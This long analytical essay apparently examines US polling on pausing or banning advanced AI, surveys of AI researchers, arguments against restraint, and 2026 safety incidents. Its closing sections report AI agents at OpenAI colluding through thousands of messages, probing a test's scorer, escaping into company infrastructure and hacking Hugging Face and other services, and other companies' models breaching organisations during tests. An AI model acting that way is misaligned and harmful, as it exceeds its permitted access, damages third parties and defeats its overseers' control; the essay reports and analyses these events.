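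Some polls ask people to choose between safety and speed. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to strengthen American competitiveness. Four-fifths of adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants more regulation, reports a similar question in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), but only 57% chose more oversight if it meant slower progress.

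A third group of polls is about pauses and bans. The most detailed is a survey by the firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The firm's slides are in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and the institute summarizes the survey in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In September 2026, Politico asked about a pause, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports the result.

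| Date | Pollster or sponsor | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,118 voters | Agree or disagree that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
| 2025 | Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | US adults | Maintain safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
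| Sept–Oct 2025 | Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Superhuman AI never, only once shown to be safe and controllable, or on easier terms | 30% never, 34% only once safe |
| Oct 2025 | Demand Progress | Voters | More government oversight, even if AI progress slows | 57% in favour |
| Feb 2026 | Pew Research Center | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at the right pace, too slowly, or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
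| July 2026 | YouGov for The Economist | 1,559 adult citizens | Too quickly, right pace or too slowly | 63%, 24%, 2% |
| Sept 2026 | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Sept 2026 | Politico | US adults | Pause more advanced models or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
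| Sept 2026 | YouGov for CBS News | 2,051 adults | Options that included slowing and stopping | Most would slow AI but not stop it |
| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

The Pew and AP-NORC rows count against the idea that "too fast" is simply what people say when they have no opinion. Pew let people say that they were not sure, and 16% did. Hardly any AP-NORC respondents fell outside its three answers, yet almost the same share said "too fast", while larger shares said "about right" and "too slow". This comparison is only suggestive because the two polls were seven months apart.

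### How much sampling error explains

Some of the variation between polls is chance. If a pollster draws n people at random and a share p gives a certain answer, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 64% in AP-NORC's sample of 2,140, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 2,140), or about 2.0 percentage points. If AP-NORC repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

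That calculation assumes a simple random sample, which no national pollster gets. Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, so pollsters give extra weight to those who are under-represented. This weighting makes the result vary more from sample to sample. The design effect measures how much weighting and other departures from simple random sampling increase the variance, and the margin of error grows with its square root.

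AP-NORC reports a margin of 2.9 points for the full sample. Without a design effect, the largest possible margin for 2,140 people would be 2.1 points, so the poll's design effect must be about 1.9. That raises the margin on the 64% from 2.0 to about 2.8 points, which puts the true share roughly between 61% and 67%. The 2,140 interviews are about as precise as 1,140 from a simple random sample. A design effect of this size is normal for a careful poll. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, with a margin of 3.5 points.

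A survey with a narrower published margin of error isn't necessarily more precise. Bryson Gillette reports a margin of 2.2 points for a sample of 2,000, which is narrower than AP-NORC's margin. But 2.2 is what the simple formula gives for a sample of that size, so the figure apparently doesn't account for weighting.

How pollsters recruit respondents also matters. AP-NORC uses a panel recruited by random sampling, while YouGov uses a panel of volunteers and weights them to resemble the country. The formula is not strictly justified for volunteers, who may be unusually interested in technology or unusually suspicious of it. The two methods produced almost the same result on the pace of AI, which is reassuring.

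Results for subgroups are much less reliable. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Tech Newsday describes younger adults in the May poll as more divided, with a third saying the pace was about right. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the people most opposed to continued development tended to be older. These results are too inconsistent to support an argument about generations. The party gap in the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats against 54% of Republicans, is too wide to dismiss in the same way, though both are majorities.

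Two polls came out in the same month. In one, 68% of respondents supported a pause and a ban, while in the other, 48% supported a pause. Sampling error cannot explain this 20-point gap.

### Why "prevent" wins and "stop" loses

The Future of Life Institute's survey found minority support for permanently banning superhuman AI but majority support for at least delaying it. Thirty percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it. The institute reports that 64% wanted it either never developed or held back until it is proven safe and controllable, so about 34% chose the delay.

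If a pollster asked that second group whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, most could agree, since they do want to prevent it for now. The pollster would report a majority of about 64% for prevention, close to the 2023 result. Another pollster might then ask the same people whether to stop AI, slow it down or carry on. Many in that group would choose to slow it down, and "stop" would lose by a wide margin even though nobody had changed their mind.

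The conditional answer can also mean very different things. One person may have two years of testing in mind, while another may think no proof will ever be good enough. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for safeguard tests at each capability threshold arguably fits the condition too. Sanders and Altman could both cite these respondents as support, though the respondents might not accept either man's standard of proof.

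People also distinguish between AGI and superintelligence when a pollster explains the difference. The survey defined "expert-level AI" as autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI as OpenAI describes it. Only 17% thought that nobody should ever develop it, compared with 30% for superhuman AI. Another 40% wanted to halt it until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute combines the two groups and describes the resulting 57% as "not bought in", though the slides give 56%, presumably because of rounding. On these figures, a permanent ban on AGI is a minority position, even though an advocate of prohibition commissioned the poll.

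Most pollsters don't define their terms. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots while 8% mentioned robots and science fiction. Someone who says that AI is advancing too quickly may be thinking of homework, fake pictures or the job market. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press, but he said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which a law against superintelligence would not affect.

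The answer format also matters. When a pollster reads out a statement and asks whether people agree, some will agree simply because it is easier or more polite. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated this in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one experiment, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a separate group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. When people had to choose between the two statements, only about 46% blamed individuals.

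The Future of Life Institute's poll shows signs of the same habit. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately: 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. An approach that the slides label as regulation like software ranked above the pause, so at least 64% must have supported it too. At least 37% of adults therefore supported both heavy regulation and regulation like software, even though software companies rarely need anyone's approval to sell their products. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, though heavily regulated development was their most popular option.

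The 64% for a pause is still useful as an upper estimate of how many people would choose a pause over the alternatives. When Politico offered one alternative, continued development, 48% chose the pause.

The Data for Progress result is probably high for related reasons. Voters gave one answer on both the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so someone who cared about only one of them had to accept or reject both. The pollsters also described the pause as allowing time for rules, which makes it sound more reasonable than a halt with no stated purpose. They asked about the bill before its sponsors introduced it, so voters could not have weighed the final text. Emphasising the bill's prison terms would probably have reduced support somewhat.

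Undecided people account for another part of the gap. Only 7% of the voters in the Data for Progress poll took neither side, compared with 21% of Politico's respondents. Among those who took a side, 73% backed the bill and 61% backed the pause in Politico's poll. Excluding the undecided therefore narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. Differences in wording and in the samples (Data for Progress polled likely voters, while Politico polled all Americans) would have to explain the rest.

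Small wording choices affect answers to the trade-off questions too. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that adequate rules already exist and that the alternative is to remove them. Demand Progress asked about more government oversight, which sounds like an expansion of government. Many Americans would keep an existing rule but hesitate to add a new one. Vigers and Lall also point out that Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so its 80% figure reflects support for caution in general and is weak evidence of support for a pause.

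### Experiments on framing and arguments

The effect of wording is hard to isolate by comparing polls from different firms, because their samples, dates and weighting also differ. In a wording experiment, a pollster randomly divides one sample and gives each part a different version of the question, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the wording.

*Experiments in Wording Questions* (Donald Rugg, 1941) describes a classic experiment that is directly relevant to bans. Pollsters asked Americans about public speeches against democracy, and 62% said that the country should not allow them, but only 46% said that it should forbid them when the question used that word instead. The two policies are logically the same, but people seem to hear forbidding as harsher than not allowing. A pollster could probably shift support for a superintelligence law by several points by asking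 whether the government should "ban" companies from building such a system instead of whether it should "allow" them to.

The early experiments on an AI pause found smaller effects. In April 2023, soon after the open letter, YouGov tested several framings of a six-month pause and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% opposed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works on effective-altruist causes, then surveyed about 2,400 adults. Jamie Elsey and David Moss reported in its *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023) that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with most of the rest neutral. They suggested that their more neutral framing might explain the lower support.

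Neutral wording therefore seems to reduce support for a pause by about ten points at most, and supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. Politico's result more than three years later was fairly similar, at 48% to 31%. Opposition may have grown a little as the idea became more familiar and more partisan, though the questions differ too much to be sure.

Arguments might change people's opinions more than question wording does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses. News about extinction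 may therefore raise support for restraint slightly, but it doesn't appear to be the main reason people are uneasy. The experiments measured concern rather than support for a law, so any effect on that support is an inference.

The Future of Life Institute's respondents rated possible benefits of AI as well as risks. For expert-level AI, 83% said curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while 64% said the highest-rated risk was a good reason to hold back. The ratings for superhuman AI were nearly equal, with 67% for solving major scientific challenges as a reason to develop it and 66% each for extinction and loss of control as reasons to hold back. A majority still wanted to wait or never proceed in both cases, which suggests that reminding people of the benefits a delay would postpone doesn't destroy support for it. But everyone read about both benefits and risks, so we can't tell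 how people who read only about benefits would have answered.

The descriptions in that survey were not entirely neutral either. Respondents read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, a claim that makes delay seem urgent. But the slides report that few respondents expected so quick a transition, which suggests that they were at least not following every cue in the descriptions.

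Opponents of a pause cite competition with China more than any other argument, and the public seems to want both American leadership in AI and some restraint. In the Gallup survey, 79% said that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and more thought that it was falling behind (22%) than moving ahead (12%). The CBS News poll found support both for developing AI faster than China and for slowing down. An older survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), similarly found that Americans tended to favour both more investment in military AI and cooperation with China to avoid an arms race.

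These wishes conflict unless China slows down too or the American lead is big enough for the US to give up some of it for safety. Few poll questions present people with that conflict. When people rate each priority separately, competing with China scores fairly low. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

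In 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked a question that included China in a direct choice between two approaches to AI. TIME reported that three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question also said the careful approach would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Respondents could therefore choose it for national-security reasons, so the question was not a fair test of whether they preferred safety to strength.

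A fairer experiment would ask everyone about the same pause and randomly vary only the stated drawback. Some respondents would read about no drawback, others would read that China would continue developing AI, and a third group might read that the pause would delay new medical treatments by two years. The drop in support from the first group to the others would measure how much of the majority depends on the pause having no stated drawback.

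Deliberative forums could produce more informed answers than polls, because participants hear from experts on both sides and discuss the question first. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI in 2023, with participants from four countries. But it dealt with how chatbots should behave, so its results have little bearing on whether to delay AGI.

### Who pays for the polls

Advocates of regulation commissioned several of the best-known polls, including the one that produced the original 63%. They choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in a headline. The press also chooses what to highlight. One headline said that 63% of Americans fear the end of humanity, but that number includes everyone who told Politico that the risk was at least moderate. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute, only 37% were concerned that AI could end the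 human race. Some of that difference may be a real change after a bad summer for AI safety, but the two questions also measured very different levels of concern.

Sponsors don't fully explain the differences, because polls by advocates don't consistently show more support for restraint than other polls do. Demand Progress, which campaigns for regulation, found 57% in favour of oversight even if it meant slower development. Gallup, working with a group devoted to American competitiveness, found 80% on a similar trade-off. That group doesn't oppose regulation as such, but it had no obvious reason to want such a high number. The difference in wording looks more important than the difference in sponsor.

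Pew and AP-NORC, which don't campaign for or against AI laws, found that about 63% and 64% of respondents think AI is moving too fast. The evidence on bans and pauses depends much more on advocates. The best check on it is Politico's poll, where 48% supported a plain pause, which suggests that supporters outnumber opponents but fall just short of a majority.

An opponent of regulation could easily lower measured support further by asking whether the government should imprison engineers for work that could cure cancer while China carried on. Such a poll would deserve the same scrutiny as one that asked whether technology billionaires should be free to gamble with everyone's lives. Fox News includes a standard warning with its own polls that question wording and order can influence results, and this applies to any poll, regardless of who pays for it.

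### Whether people hold these views firmly

A more serious objection is that many respondents have no real opinion until someone asks. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse followed the same people over several years and found that many changed their answers on policy questions almost at random. George Bishop and colleagues later asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third offered an opinion.

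The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill looks vulnerable to this. Its sponsors announced it on 3 September, six days before the results came out, yet 93% of voters took a side. Most of them had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the pollster's description. Data for Progress found that they liked the sound of a pause and a ban, but an advertising campaign against the bill could change many of their answers.

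General attitudes have been much more stable. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. "More concerned" rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It has stayed within two points of that for about three years, through many new products and a good deal of advertising. It was 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Only 9% are now more excited than concerned.

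Most shifts in opinion have been towards restraint. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of respondents who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. According to Gallup (2026), trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over about the same period, though it remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Stable totals do not prove that individuals kept the same opinions. If one person in five changed from "concerned" to "excited" and an equal number changed the other way, Pew's figures would look the same. Only surveys that re-interview the same people can rule this out. But random switching would tend to push answers towards an even split, and a ratio of 52 to 9 is far from that. Most people seem settled in their worry about AI, but much less settled in their views about what Congress should do.

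In the Future of Life Institute's survey, which tested respondents on what AI can already do, 79% of those with high scores called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. This suggests that ignorance doesn't explain worry about AI, but the test partly measures that worry. It included questions on whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to say yes to both, and so to score well. People who rated their own AI knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development, with 46% in favour of it.

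### How much AI matters to voters

A large majority in favor of a law has little political force if its members vote on other issues. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found that 72% of adults worried little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects on society, even though a majority would have supported a pause. Eight in ten people told AP-NORC that human control of AI was an important priority, but that doesn't show they would vote on it. They could call any number of other issues important too, and didn't have to rank AI against concerns such as food prices.

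AI is more prominent now than in 2023, and the Los Angeles Times reported before the 2026 election that data centres featured prominently in major races. Sanders thinks this helped candidates who opposed the advance of AI, but the Associated Press attributed the Democratic victory to other issues.

The September polling gives some reason to side with the Associated Press. Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which should have helped the Democrats. But only 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither party could do a good job. AI can hardly explain a landslide when voters saw almost no difference between the parties on it. It may still have decided particular races where one candidate took a clear stand.

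Even in those races, voters may not have been thinking about superintelligence. Common Dreams reports an Associated Press finding that about 60% of people, regardless of party, support limits on new data centres, and that they worry about local water supplies and electricity prices. A candidate could win those votes by opposing a data centre, without having any opinion on AGI. Sanders's earlier proposal for a construction moratorium therefore has a more obvious constituency than his ban on superintelligence, though the polls show majorities for both kinds of restraint.

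## Surveys and public statements of AI researchers and staff

About 64% of Americans say that AI is developing too fast, but AI researchers are more divided. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked them which global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. In the same survey, 51% put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. At least one researcher in six therefore put the chance that high but did not choose a slower pace.

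### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered the questions in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio. That was 19 months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The table compares the researchers' answers with those from the previous round, which AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

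| | 2023 round | 2024 round, published 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Would prefer "much slower" progress | 5% | 9% |

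The median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, which exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to another when only a few of them change their minds. If two in every hundred respondents to the later survey had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump this way, rose by only about two percentage points.

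The question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute overstated the result in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) when he described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The institute thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would be catastrophic.

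The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Both milestones also require more than AGI does, if AGI means matching people at most cognitive work, so AGI would presumably come sooner.

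The survey had a response rate of 10%, so it would exaggerate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses the 2023 round to argue that they mostly weren't. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

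That last result is good evidence against bias, but it also makes the 5% weaker evidence of the risk, because some of the respondents could not remember ever having thought about the subject. AI Impacts acknowledges that the forecasts are rough, but says that they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that policy has to rest on guesses about the future anyway. The sample also probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because AI Impacts finds respondents through academic publications and those companies now publish less.

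Researchers sound less alarmed in surveys that don't ask directly about extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their worries, and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks. The survey was done in the summer of 2024, and AI Impacts, which has an interest in how it compares with its own survey, puts the response rate at 4%. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% of respondents were seriously concerned about false information.

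Later surveys are smaller. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of more than nine points, so the result is not clearly different from AI Impacts' 34%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping. This may be the same survey, with the figure also counting those who would stop altogether.

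The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction from AI. Their answers were so divided that an average would describe hardly anyone's view. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60% to 80% by 2050, others thought the evidence was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

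Some similar-sounding figures cover much milder outcomes. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts told the MIT AI Risk Initiative that there was a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. But "catastrophic harm" included financial losses of over $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

### Why the expected date matters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of experts for specific predictions and later checks their accuracy. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected it in 2047. The institute's high standard for AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

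Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. Combining the medians gives a rough chance of AGI by 2050:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

On these figures, AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive after 2050 or never.

Others expect it far sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, said in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion now seemed likely in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. These three judgements are not independent, because the people who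 make such forecasts form a small circle (Christiano and Cotra are married). Mother Jones reports that most of that circle still expects the extreme risks in a few years, not months.

Their main new evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The long forecasts also have problems. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

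If AGI is 24 years away, Congress loses little by waiting. A pause now would postpone useful products to prevent a danger that later researchers will understand much better. If AI starts building its own successors in 2027, a law will probably come too late, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029 and a new department takes years to set up. The case for legislating soon is strongest if AGI arrives between about 2029 and 2035, because a law passed in the next few years could be working by then.

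Congress also has to consider the chance that AGI arrives much earlier than the median forecast. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance that they would by 2027. A risk of that size may justify a law that applies only once a system reaches a dangerous level of ability, because such a law would have few drawbacks if AGI is decades away. An immediate pause would have large drawbacks either way. Distant forecasts for AGI are therefore a stronger argument against the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill than against a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one.

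### What the signed statements asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

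The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. This is closer to a pause than to a permanent ban, but it had no time limit and might never end. The statement did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and surveys suggest they are far from one. The prohibition would not cover AGI that fell short of superintelligence.

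In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a much more cautious statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Signing the statement was consistent with opposing any slowdown in 2026.

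In September, a smaller group of current employees went further and endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who works on software at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Only this smaller group backed a particular bill, so it would be misleading to count the 1,200 as supporters of a ban.

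Signatures also can't show what share of researchers agree, because nobody records who declined to sign. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the median attendee put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey said 5%. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but the main reason for the gap is probably that worried people are more likely to go to events about existential risk.

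Signatures can show that some well-informed people hold a view strongly enough to put their names to it, occasionally to their own detriment. Employees who call for limits on their own company's products speak against their financial interest, at least if they own shares. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic in September, and Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in public and put the risk above 10% within ten years. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this was his personal estimate and that he rated the risk from today's models as low. His warning therefore supports limiting future systems more than it supports withdrawing current ones.

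### The case against holding AI back

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI development would make society less safe. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to be redesigned around it. Developers have to turn a new ability into a product, people have to adopt it, and institutions have to change how they work. These steps are slow, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, AI will not take over suddenly, so no law is needed to prevent that.

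They argue that even a very capable AI system is dangerous only if it has power, such as access to money, networks or machinery. People can limit that access, they say, with familiar measures such as audits, minimal permissions and automatic cut-offs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restriction makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, everyone depends on the same few models, and one flaw can do damage everywhere. Defenders lose access to good tools while criminals ignore the law. As training gets cheaper, governments need ever more surveillance to enforce the limits, and when somebody does evade them, society has no practice in coping. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences, require companies to report incidents and protect whistle-blowers. Their objection applies to the Sanders and Casar bill because it would ban possession of systems that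 can hack, an ability a hospital needs to find holes in its own network.

Later events have weakened the part about slow adoption, at least inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it merged as of November 2026. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These are the companies' own measures of volume, and an agent's workday may achieve much less than a person's. Even so, these companies adopted AI within a few years at most, and theirs is the one industry where adoption could speed up AI itself. The Hugging Face attack also happened during an internal test, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented it.

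The argument about resilience is as strong as before, because nothing that happened in 2026 suggests that defenders would be better off without capable models or that depending on a handful of companies is safe.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a more technical objection. He told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. One of his long-standing arguments concerns accumulating errors. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

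(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, the probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. He also argues that models trained on text lack the understanding of the physical world that a child gets from seeing and touching things. If he is right, a pause on large language models would delay useful products without preventing AGI, which would come from some other design. TVW quotes his view that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", which a strict licensing law might make worse.

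LeCun's argument about errors has held up poorly. Models now check their work and fix mistakes, so their errors are not independent and can be corrected. A system that failed in the way the formula predicts could not write most of a company's software. But success at programming doesn't refute his point about the physical world, and many researchers still agree with his conclusion. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Since 66% also said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must think that the breakthrough has happened or is close. AGI could therefore come soon even if LeCun is right about language models.

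In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, responded to the warnings of September 2026 by objecting that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade fails that test, because humanity's survival would not refute it. Anthropic's redactions make her objection harder to dismiss. But assurances that AI will never escape control are no easier to test, and some of the warnings are specific enough to be proved wrong. Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027, for example, will look right or wrong within about 13 months.

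Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could make a virus that wiped out humanity. The steps have to happen in the right order, temperature and environment, and one error can ruin the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligent system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work, but that person would face the same practical difficulties. Xing's objection still stands against this route to extinction, though it doesn't apply to an AI that took control of computer networks or governments without killing everyone.

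## Incidents and company pauses observed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, making warnings that AI might take over computer networks less hypothetical. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, then paused again in September after another escape. Anthropic and Meta also held work back. These events are evidence about how well developers control their systems and whether they stop when control fails.

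### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were taking a test of how well they could attack software. They broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were at most 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, often because their tasks were impossible.

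The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to respond fully after one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. A law that relied on companies to report danger would have achieved little in those weeks, because the people who would have reported it did not know there was anything to report.

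### Breaches by other companies' AI

AI from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other companies' systems during tests, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred in tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

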